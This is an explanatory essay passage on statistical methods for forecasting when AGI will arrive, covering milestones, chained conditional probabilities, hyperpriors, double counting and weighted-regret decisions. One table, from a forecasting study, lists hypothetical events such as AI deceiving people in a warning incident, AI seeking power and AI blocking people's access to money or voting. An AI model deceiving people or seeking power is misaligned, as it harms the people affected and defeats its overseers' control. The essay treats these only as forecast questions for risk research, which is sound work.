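| Not yet | 0.9% |

The break-even date is when the average of λ is the same with and without the milestone. Without the milestone, the average is 1/369. With it, the average is 2/(369 + 10s). The two are equal when 10s = 369, or in year 37, so the table's 2.65% for that year is almost the same as the baseline's 2.64%. The date falls there because, if AGI's rate is 1/369, a milestone ten times as fast takes 36.9 years on average. Reaching it sooner suggests that AI is easier than the forecaster had thought, and reaching it later suggests that AI is harder.

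So a forecaster who has been waiting for a milestone ends up more optimistic about AGI than one who never considered it only if the milestone came early enough. The waiting forecaster would have grown steadily more pessimistic, and by year 60 would have given AGI only a 1.0% chance in the following ten years. Reaching the milestone then would have raised that to 2.1%. The achievement always raises the estimate, but the increase may not make up for the decline during a long wait.

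Even a milestone reached at the very start would raise today's forecast to only 5.2%, about twice the baseline. A much higher forecast would require several early milestones, or a model in which completing one brings AGI closer.

Whether a milestone raises or lowers the forecast depends on how soon the forecaster expected it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, year 41. If chess had three times AGI's rate, this raises the baseline forecast to 3.9%. If it had ten times the rate, the forecast is 2.5%, and if thirty times, 1.2%. A forecaster who picks the multiple after seeing the date can get any of these results, so the multiple should come from predictions people made before the event.

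### Recalculating after a breakthrough

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's study, objected to how it handles change over time. If AGI requires a sequence of three breakthroughs, he argued, a forecaster has to recalculate the parameters after each one. He thought it might not matter that AGI combines several goals, but he considered the order of breakthroughs and their effect on the parameters important and wanted the study to give them more attention. Other events would also change the chance of success, such as a government turning against AI research or a country attacking a rival that had made a major breakthrough.

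Suppose, for example, that AGI takes three steps in order, each with a first-trial probability of 1/30 and one virtual success. If researchers have been stuck on the first step since 1956, the chance that they complete all three in 2027–2036 is about 0.1%. If they have completed two and started on the last in 2021, only six failures count against that step, and the chance is 22%. A breakthrough therefore leaves fewer steps to complete and also restarts the count of failures, because researchers could not have failed at a step before reaching it.

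Davidson left such calculations out of his main forecast because they require controversial assumptions about the state of AI research, which his project was meant to avoid. He would like others to develop sequential models further by including alternative routes to AGI and uncertainty about the number of goals.

This is a good reason to leave breakthroughs out of a starting forecast, but it doesn't answer Halpern once a forecaster begins to add evidence of progress. The forecaster then has to decide which achievements were necessary steps and how many steps are left, and people who disagree about the nature of AGI will disagree about both.

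### Deciding in advance what a milestone would mean

Forecasters can make these judgments before a milestone is reached. If M is the milestone, the probability of AGI must satisfy

P(AGI) = P(M) × P(AGI | M) + P(not M) × P(AGI | not M).

If a milestone has a 20% chance of being reached by the end of 2028, a forecaster who would raise the baseline's 2.6% to 6% upon success has to lower it to 1.8% upon failure. Raising the forecast after a success but leaving it unchanged after a failure is inconsistent, and writing down both numbers exposes the mistake.

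*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, tested a way of finding informative milestones. Its final question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The results therefore concern danger from AI, not the date of AGI, but the method would work for either.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, proposed events that would change it substantially, and estimated what the probability would be if each event happened. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 questions went into a longer survey. The superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each of these, and 11 experts answered a few questions each. The next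 table shows how each event would multiply the two groups' probability of extinction, which averaged 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| AI deceives people in a serious warning incident, by 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
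| A computer passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet, by about 2030 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A forecaster who would multiply their estimate of the risk by 13.4 after an event can give that event at most a 7.5% chance without making their probabilities incoherent. The survey software asked people to revise answers that broke this limit.

An event that would cause a huge update is still a poor thing to watch for if it almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ranked questions by the share of uncertainty about extinction that answering each would be expected to remove. For the superforecasters, the highest share was 6.3%, for a question about a disaster in which AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective. The share for the Turing test question, one of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites, was only 0.27%. Interview questions due by 2030 were on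 average nine times as informative as popular questions from those websites.

By the same measure, learning whether the AGI milestone in the earlier example was reached would remove about 3.7% of the uncertainty, even though reaching it would more than double the forecast. The milestone would probably not be reached, in which case the forecast would fall by less than a percentage point.

The two groups also learn from different events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes related work with both groups, explains that sceptics were usually unmoved by theory but would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The people who were already worried would also treat the absence of such demonstrations as evidence, and would become less worried if years of further progress passed without them.

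These numbers come from only four to six experts per question, so one strong opinion could decide a ranking. McCaslin and colleagues planned to check, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone make the same kind of forecast on four of the most informative events, each paired with the extinction question.

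### The time between milestones

A conditional forecast can also estimate the time between one milestone and the next. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when an AI system would first pass a short list of tests, a milestone well short of Davidson's AGI. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from that milestone to superintelligent AI. The median forecast, from 320 forecasters, was 30 months. Together, they gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within ten years and a 12% chance that it would take more than fifty.

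By late October 2025 the median was 33 months, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 9 to 135 months. On a companion question about a superintelligent "oracle", Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 22 months, and the middle half ran from 5 to 159 months. Even if everyone agreed that weak AGI had just arrived, a forecaster using these figures would be unsure whether the next milestone was months or more than a decade away.

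The forecasts look inconsistent. In October 2025, the median date was October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for general AI by a stricter definition, a gap of 68 months, yet the median forecast for the lag from weak AGI to superintelligence was only 33 months. The conflict arises partly because medians of long-tailed waiting times can't simply be added. Assuming that the wait for weak AGI is independent of the lag after it, and fitting a lognormal curve to the quartiles of each, gives a median date for superintelligence of about mid-2033. Adding 33 months to October 2027 gives mid-2030. The later date still leaves no time between general AI and superintelligence, perhaps because about 1,800 people had forecast general AI and only 332 had forecast the lag.

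Treating the wait for weak AGI and the lag after it as independent may be wrong too. If weak AGI comes early because AI research is easier than people thought, the lag should also be shorter. A forecaster who expects this should revise their estimate of the lag when weak AGI arrives, instead of adding the old estimate to the arrival date.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

Long chains of conditions raise the same question of dependence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) divides its forecast into ten events that all have to happen by 2043, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

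| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
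| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Under the baseline prior at the end of 2022, the chance of AGI over the following twenty years was 5.2%. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and that companies have already deployed at scale. Davidson's AGI is software, so it doesn't need robots or a vast expansion of chip production. Removing those two conditions raises the product to 1.4%.

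Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework multiplying ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They consider whether their chain is unfair, either because it overlooks parallel paths to AGI or because its probabilities are not fully conditional. Someone who estimates each step as it looks from today will miss how success at one step raises the odds of the next.

Correlation between the steps can make a very large difference. If the first five figures were unconditional and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all five would be 1.1%. With the same five figures, it would be 16% if the same underlying progress drove every step, so that any world with the hardest step also had the other four.

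Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that they did condition, by assuming that a world on the way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today and has much cheaper chips. They also point out, correctly, that success at one step can lower the odds of later ones. A country that sees a rival close to AGI has more reason to start a war, and governments have more reason to regulate.

The defence is weaker for the amount of computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% for running costs starts from an estimate of the brain's computation, which has a wide margin of error. But if people have invented the algorithms by 2043, AGI is more likely to be cheap to run, because cheap systems are easier to develop and test. The adjustments they list in their defence don't include this one.

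Suppose that AGI is equally likely to need little computation or a lot. Suppose also that the chance of inventing the algorithms is 90% if it needs little and 30% if it needs a lot, which averages to the paper's 60%. Finally, suppose that the chance of reaching the cost target is 30% if it needs little and 2% if it needs a lot, which averages to the paper's 16%. Once the algorithms exist, the probability that AGI needs little computation rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of reaching the cost target rises from 16% to 23%.

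The same reasoning applies to chip production, which they think would be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. AGI that is already cheap to run probably needs fewer wafers. If that raises their 46% estimate for chip production to 80%, the two corrections together raise the final figure from 0.4% to 1.0%.

So the criticism is partly right, but it can't make the forecast high by itself. For the forecast to reach 10%, the typical probability in the chain would have to rise from 58% to 79%. Most people who give AGI by 2043 a high probability disagree with the estimates for algorithms, learning and cost.

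Progress would also matter most on those three steps. If companies completed all of them tomorrow, the probabilities of the remaining seven would multiply to 10%. Even this would be too low, because the 60% chance of having enough robots by 2043 is an average that includes scenarios where the earlier steps take until 2042. If companies finished those steps in 2027, they would have sixteen years left to build the robots.

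### Milestones reached by another route

Researchers may also reach a milestone without getting closer to AGI. A narrow trick weakens the evidence from a high test score, and with a milestone it also affects how to count the waiting time. For example, researchers might also be able to reach the earlier milestone, the one with ten times AGI's rate, by a shortcut that has a 2% chance of succeeding each year however hard AGI is.

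| What the forecaster knows about a milestone reached in year 10 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|
| Researchers took the route that shares AGI's difficulty | 4.1% |
| Researchers may have taken either route | 3.1% |
| Researchers took the shortcut | 2.1% |

The last figure is below the baseline's 2.6% because researchers had failed for ten years to reach the milestone by the route related to AGI, and reaching it by a shortcut doesn't change that. If nobody knows which route they took, a late milestone is also more likely than an early one to have come from a shortcut. In year 60 the forecast with an unknown route is 1.4%, compared with 2.0% if shortcuts are impossible.

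People once thought that beating a chess grandmaster would require something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue did it with specialised hardware that searched through enormous numbers of positions. Test designers have since tried to prevent such shortcuts. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar environments with no instructions, so it has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecaster who had named "solves ARC-AGI-3" as a milestone would have had to specify the setup.

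People also disagree about whether the largest milestone, AGI itself, has been reached. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim AGI by the end of that year. Less than a year later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Their statements can't serve as a milestone in any of these models, because nobody can say what probability a forecaster should have given them in advance.

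The opposite error can occur when a milestone comes late because nobody tried to reach it. One condition for weak AGI on Metaculus is that the system learn to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, in under a hundred hours of play. AI companies have little commercial reason to work on this. If this condition is the last to be met, a forecaster using the shared-difficulty model would take the delay as evidence that AGI is hard, when it only shows that the companies were working on other things.

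## Combining models without counting evidence twice

The models described so far give very different chances of AGI in 2027–2036. The baseline gives 2.6%. A prior that treats growth in effective compute as extra trials gives about 15% if it includes algorithmic progress since 1956, and a threshold model with an average gap of 150 index points gives 61%. A forecaster who can't choose between them can use a hyperprior to assign a weight to each. The forecaster must then update the weights on evidence, counting each piece only once.

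### Why the weights have to change

Updating a hyperprior means multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. A second version of Davidson's red-button example shows why keeping the weights fixed is not better, although he at first thought that it might be and that updating them was optional.

Alex gives equal weight to the theory that each press of the button has a 50% chance of making a sound and the theory that the button never makes a sound. He keeps these weights fixed whatever happens, so he puts the chance of a sound at 25% before every press. The probability of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%, and the probability of at least one sound is 58%. But half of Alex's weight is on the theory that the button is always silent, so the chance of at least one sound can't be more than 50%.

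If Alex instead works out the answer for three presses under each theory and averages the results, he gets 44%. He now has two prices for the same bet. A trader could sell him a ticket for 57 cents that pays a dollar if any of the three presses makes a sound, then buy it back for 44 cents, so Alex would lose 13 cents whether or not the button makes a sound.

Updating the weights after each press removes the conflict. The weight on the first theory falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two, so the chances of a sound on the three presses are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10. The probability of three silent presses is then 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10, or 56%, which agrees with the 44% chance of at least one sound.

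Forecasts of AGI work the same way. Averaging the models' probabilities of AGI within ten years using today's weights gives the right answer, but a forecaster who averages their yearly probabilities has to adjust the weights after each year without AGI.

Davidson tried this with equal starting weights on three first-trial probabilities, using yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight at the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
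|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Fixed weights give a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and updated weights give 5.4%. Moving the calculation to the end of 2026 gives a chance of 5.9% with fixed weights and 3.3% with updated weights for the following ten years.

Most of the difference comes from the 1/10 version, under which AGI would probably have arrived already. With only the 1/100 and 1/1000 versions, updating lowers Davidson's forecast for 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. He also paired a calendar-year prior with an aggressive version that counts increases in computation. The aggressive version's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%. When he paired the same calendar-year prior with the evolution anchor, which counts failures only from 10²¹ operations, the anchor's weight rose to 55% because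 it had counted very few failures.

The models being combined can also include the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, which gives AGI's absence a probability of 100%. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a weight of 20%. By the end of 2020, its weight is 23% if the other model has a first-trial probability of 1/300, but 67% if that probability is 1/10. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 then lowers the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. Davidson finds such a large shift towards impossibility implausible, and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

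### Comparing the models on progress

With evidence of progress, E, the rule has one more factor:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(no AGI so far | model) × P(E | model, no AGI so far).

A constant-hazard prior has no value for the last factor because it gives only the chance of AGI in each year, not the chance of any test score. Leaving the factor out for that model is equivalent to setting it to 1, as if the benchmark results were certain under that prior. A threshold model that gave the results a 60% chance would then lose weight relative to the constant-hazard prior, even though that prior made no prediction about them.

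The forecaster therefore has to attach a benchmark forecast to the constant-hazard prior, and that choice can decide how the prior compares with the threshold model. A trend line drawn before the results came out would have made them about as probable as the threshold model did, so the progress would favour neither. In 2022, superforecasters gave an IMO gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and attaching forecasts like theirs would make the prior score badly. Both forecasts are compatible with a constant hazard, so a low score may show only that the forecaster chose a poor benchmark forecast.

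The resulting likelihoods show how much the weights can matter, though they are not measurements. Suppose the forecaster decides that the gains had a 20% chance under the constant-hazard prior, 40% under the input-driven model and 60% under the threshold model, a ratio of 1:2:3. If the three models start with equal weights, the combined chance of AGI in 2027–2036 rises from 26% to 36%. If the three probabilities are instead 3%, 15% and 60%, the ratio is 1:5:20 and the combined chance rises to 50%.

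These figures don't account for the fact that AGI has not been developed yet. Under the baseline, the probability of seventy years without AGI was 81%. Under the input-driven model it was only 41%, because rapid growth in effective compute means many more failed trials. Under the threshold model, which here assumes a constant chance of AGI per point, the probability of no AGI so far depends on where the count begins. It is 73% if we count only the 48 points gained since GPT-4, and 14% if we count from 1956 and suppose AI has gained 300 points since then.

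| Likelihoods of progress | Absence ignored | Points counted since GPT-4 | 300 points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 26% | 27% | 12% |
| 1:2:3 | 36% | 39% | 19% |
| 1:5:20 | 50% | 53% | 36% |

If the count starts at GPT-4, AGI's absence slightly raises the forecast, because the input-driven model loses weight and the threshold model's gain outweighs the baseline's. Counting 300 points lowers the forecast much more, cancelling most of the increase from even the strongest evidence of progress in the table. The 300 is only an example, since the index doesn't go back to 1956, but a forecaster who starts the threshold model's count in 2023 should have a reason for ignoring the earlier failures.

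### How the same evidence enters twice

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, proved that updating weights by likelihood gives the same weights whether one learns E₁ first, E₂ first, or both at once. Learning the same fact twice should change nothing, because once a forecaster knows the fact, every model gives it a probability of 1. The correct factor for the second piece of evidence is P(E₂ | model, E₁). Double counting happens when a forecaster uses P(E₂ | model) instead, as if E₁ were still unknown.

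Forecasters can easily count growth in computation twice. The input-driven model's 15% forecast already includes it as extra trials. Suppose a forecaster then applies a Bayes factor of 3 for benchmark gains over the same years, which raises the forecast to 35%. If the extra computation produced most of those gains, the forecaster should estimate how probable the scores were given the computation that companies used. If that probability is 88% when AGI is near and 80% when it is far away, the Bayes factor is only 1.1, and the forecast is 16%. Effective compute creates a larger overlap because it includes algorithmic efficiency, which people estimate from test scores.

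Double counting is a mild problem in Davidson's study. His conversion from researcher-years to computation relies on the ImageNet result, and he acknowledges that his rule against using AI's achievements doesn't strictly allow this. Anyone who updates his computation forecast on image-recognition results should leave out the ImageNet result, because the forecast already uses it.

Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the baseline from 2.6% to 5.0%, because AI research has grown unusually fast. A forecaster who expects that growth might instead account for it by choosing a first-trial probability of 1/100, which gives 5.6% with calendar years. Doing both gives 8.3%, but counts the growth twice. Davidson advises putting more weight on the calendar-year version if the first-trial probability already allows for fast growth. The forecaster could also keep the researcher-year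 version and return to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

Recent progress is harder to keep out of a prior, because anyone choosing one in 2026 already knows what AI systems can do. Suppose impressive language models persuade a forecaster to raise the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100. The forecaster then updates on the same progress, judging it ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The resulting forecast is 37%, compared with 21% had the forecaster started from 1/300. Forecasters can check for this error by asking whether they would have chosen the same first-trial probability if AI had made no progress since 2010. A probability based on the median time that other ambitious fields took to succeed passes this test.

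The start-time needs the same check. Davidson's reason for considering 2000, the falling price of computing power, doesn't depend on how well AI has worked since. Someone who ignores earlier failures because modern methods look promising has already used the evidence that those methods work, and would count it twice by updating on it again.

A model can have an unfair advantage if a forecaster judges it on the same results used to estimate its parameters. The threshold model's speed of 14 points a year comes from record scores since September 2024, so the model will fit those scores well. To test it fairly, the forecaster could estimate the speed from results through 2025 and compare the model's predictions with 2026 results.

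A forecaster can also count AGI's non-arrival twice, which makes the forecast too low. Davidson warns against giving a model a small starting weight because it predicted that AGI would arrive early. In his example with three first-trial probabilities, someone might start from weights of 7.4%, 36% and 56% because they seem sensible today, and then update on the years without AGI since 1956. This lowers the forecast for 2036 from 5.4% to 3.9%. The starting weights should be ones that the forecaster would have accepted in 1956.

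A hyperprior can also duplicate uncertainty that a prior already contains. With half a virtual success, a hundred years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/500. If a forecaster splits the weight equally between starting chances of 1/200 and 1/600, the average still starts at 1/300, but the same failures lower it to 1/550. Davidson found that using 0.65 virtual successes instead of 0.5 brings the result back to 1/500, so this overlap is small.

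### Expert forecasts and near-duplicate models

Expert forecasts usually reflect results that a forecaster consulting them has already used. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly towards earlier dates after major model releases. Suppose a forecaster has already moved from 2.6% to 21% because of progress that includes one such release. The release also moves a market from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the market's odds by four. If the forecaster then multiplies their own odds by four, their forecast rises to 52%, even though the market's move may reflect no information that they lacked.

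Forecasts made before the release avoid the overlap. Another way to avoid it is to ask experts how likely they would have considered the results if AGI were near, and how likely if it were far away. Their answers help set the Bayes factor for the results instead of adding another one. If experts have seen unreleased models, their forecasts contain new information, but the forecaster should update only on the part of their view that comes from those models.

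Agreement between experts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in three methods they call independent: surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. People who use different methods still follow the same AI results, so their agreement deserves much less weight than agreement between three independent sources. Company forecasts and investment also overlap as evidence, because the firms that spend most on AI often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive.

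Sarma and colleagues recommend looking at the model of technological change behind each forecast instead of averaging forecasts as independent data points. This also helps avoid double counting within the hyperprior. Suppose the forecaster replaces the single threshold model with three, whose average gaps are 50, 150 and 500 points. Equal weights on all five models give a 39% chance of AGI in 2027–2036. If the three threshold models together get one-third of the weight, the chance is 26%. Splitting one model into three adds no evidence about AI, so it shouldn't raise the forecast by itself. Davidson avoided this problem by dividing computation's 30% share into 5%, 10% and 15% for its three versions.

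### Moving the prior towards other forecasts

Davidson also describes a less formal way to use other evidence, in which the forecaster starts from the prior and moves further towards other forecasts the more they trust them. He mentions surveys of experts and a colleague's estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need, both of which gave higher probabilities than his study. Economic evidence could move the forecast in either direction. The steady growth of American income per person over 150 years is a reason to doubt that AGI will soon transform the economy, while some models of the much longer history of world output predict faster growth this century.

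He gives no formula, and the choice of formula can change the result considerably. Suppose the prior gives 2.6%, a survey gives 50%, and the forecaster puts 20% of the weight on the survey. Averaging the probabilities gives 12%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 5.3%.

It is also hard to know how much to trust a survey. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who trusts the survey still has to decide which question better matches AGI.

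Averaging limits the damage from double counting because an average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it. Multiplying Bayes factors has no such limit. But overlapping forecasts can still leave the prior with too little weight in an average. Averaging a 2% baseline equally with one 50% forecast gives 26%, and adding two more 50% forecasts that repeat the first raises the result to 38%. The forecaster should decide how much weight the overlapping forecasts deserve as a group, then divide that weight among them.

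### Whether to combine them at all

A combined probability doesn't show how much the models disagree. Equal weights on 2.6%, 15% and 61% give 26%, the same result as three models that all gave 26%. Halpern objected to this loss of information in his review of Davidson's study. Someone would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to a coin they know nothing about, but they should be much more confident in the first figure. Halpern wanted a set of probability distributions with a weight on each, and a way to allow for considerations nobody had thought of. He also thought the chance of AGI by 2036 matters mainly for making decisions, which the study didn't discuss.

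Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem using a robot that has fallen down some stairs while delivering a thousand cupcakes. The fall broke one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high, or ten cupcakes if they are fifteen feet high. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or check the damage, which reduces its pay-off. With the pay-offs in the example, checking is best if the two heights are equally likely. A 51% chance of the lower stairs makes continuing best, and a 51% chance of the higher stairs makes going back best. If the robot has no idea how high the stairs are, such small differences in probability are a poor basis for the decision.

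The robot couldn't learn if it kept both hypotheses without weighting them. If a passer-by reports that the first hundred cupcakes are intact, one broken cupcake becomes more plausible than ten, but the robot would still have the same two unweighted hypotheses. Similarly, a forecaster who reports only a range from 2.6% to 61% can't show that evidence favours one end of it.

Halpern and Leung therefore give each distribution a weight and update that weight by likelihood, as in a hyperprior. They scale the weights so that the largest is 1, rather than making them sum to 1. The passer-by's report had a 90% probability if one cupcake was broken and about 35% if ten were, so if both hypotheses start with a weight of 1, the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls to about 0.39.

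They then use the weights to compare regrets. The regret of an action is how much worse its result is than that of the best available action. For each action, they multiply the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight. They choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Because only the largest value counts, adding a second copy of a model makes no difference.

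If one unchanging process generates the observations, the weights almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to that process, and the rule eventually gives the same results as ordinary expected value. Halpern and Leung stress that their updating method is appropriate only if the process is stable, which it isn't when, for example, someone tosses a coin with a different bias each round. AI research may not be stable in this sense. If AI systems take over the research, a model that was given more weight because it predicted well when people did the work may no longer warrant that weight.

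Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. He wrote that combining the models is fine for someone who maximises expected value, and that comparing other decision rules would mean specifying possible actions and their value for different AGI arrival dates. He agreed that his study probably left out unknown considerations and said he would welcome work on such rules.

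He also gave an example in which the rules give different answers. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Four models predict that AGI is far away and a fifth predicts that it is near, all with equal weight. Investing has an expected value of 0.6, which is less than 1, so the usual rule recommends not investing. But the largest regret from investing is 1 and the largest regret from not investing is 2, so Halpern's rule recommends investing.

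The two rules disagree in the same way for the three AGI models if "near" means by 2036. With equal weights, the combined chance of AGI by then is 26%, and investing has an expected value of about 0.8, compared with 1 for not investing. The largest expected regret is 0.97 for investing (under the baseline) and 1.22 for not investing (under the threshold model), so Halpern's rule again favours investing. Updating the weights on progress likelihoods of 1:2:3 raises the combined chance to 36%, and both rules then favour investing.

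Halpern's rule doesn't always favour preparing for AGI. If the loss from investing needlessly were 1.5 instead of 1, the largest expected regret from investing would be 1.46 with equal weights, and the rule would favour not investing.
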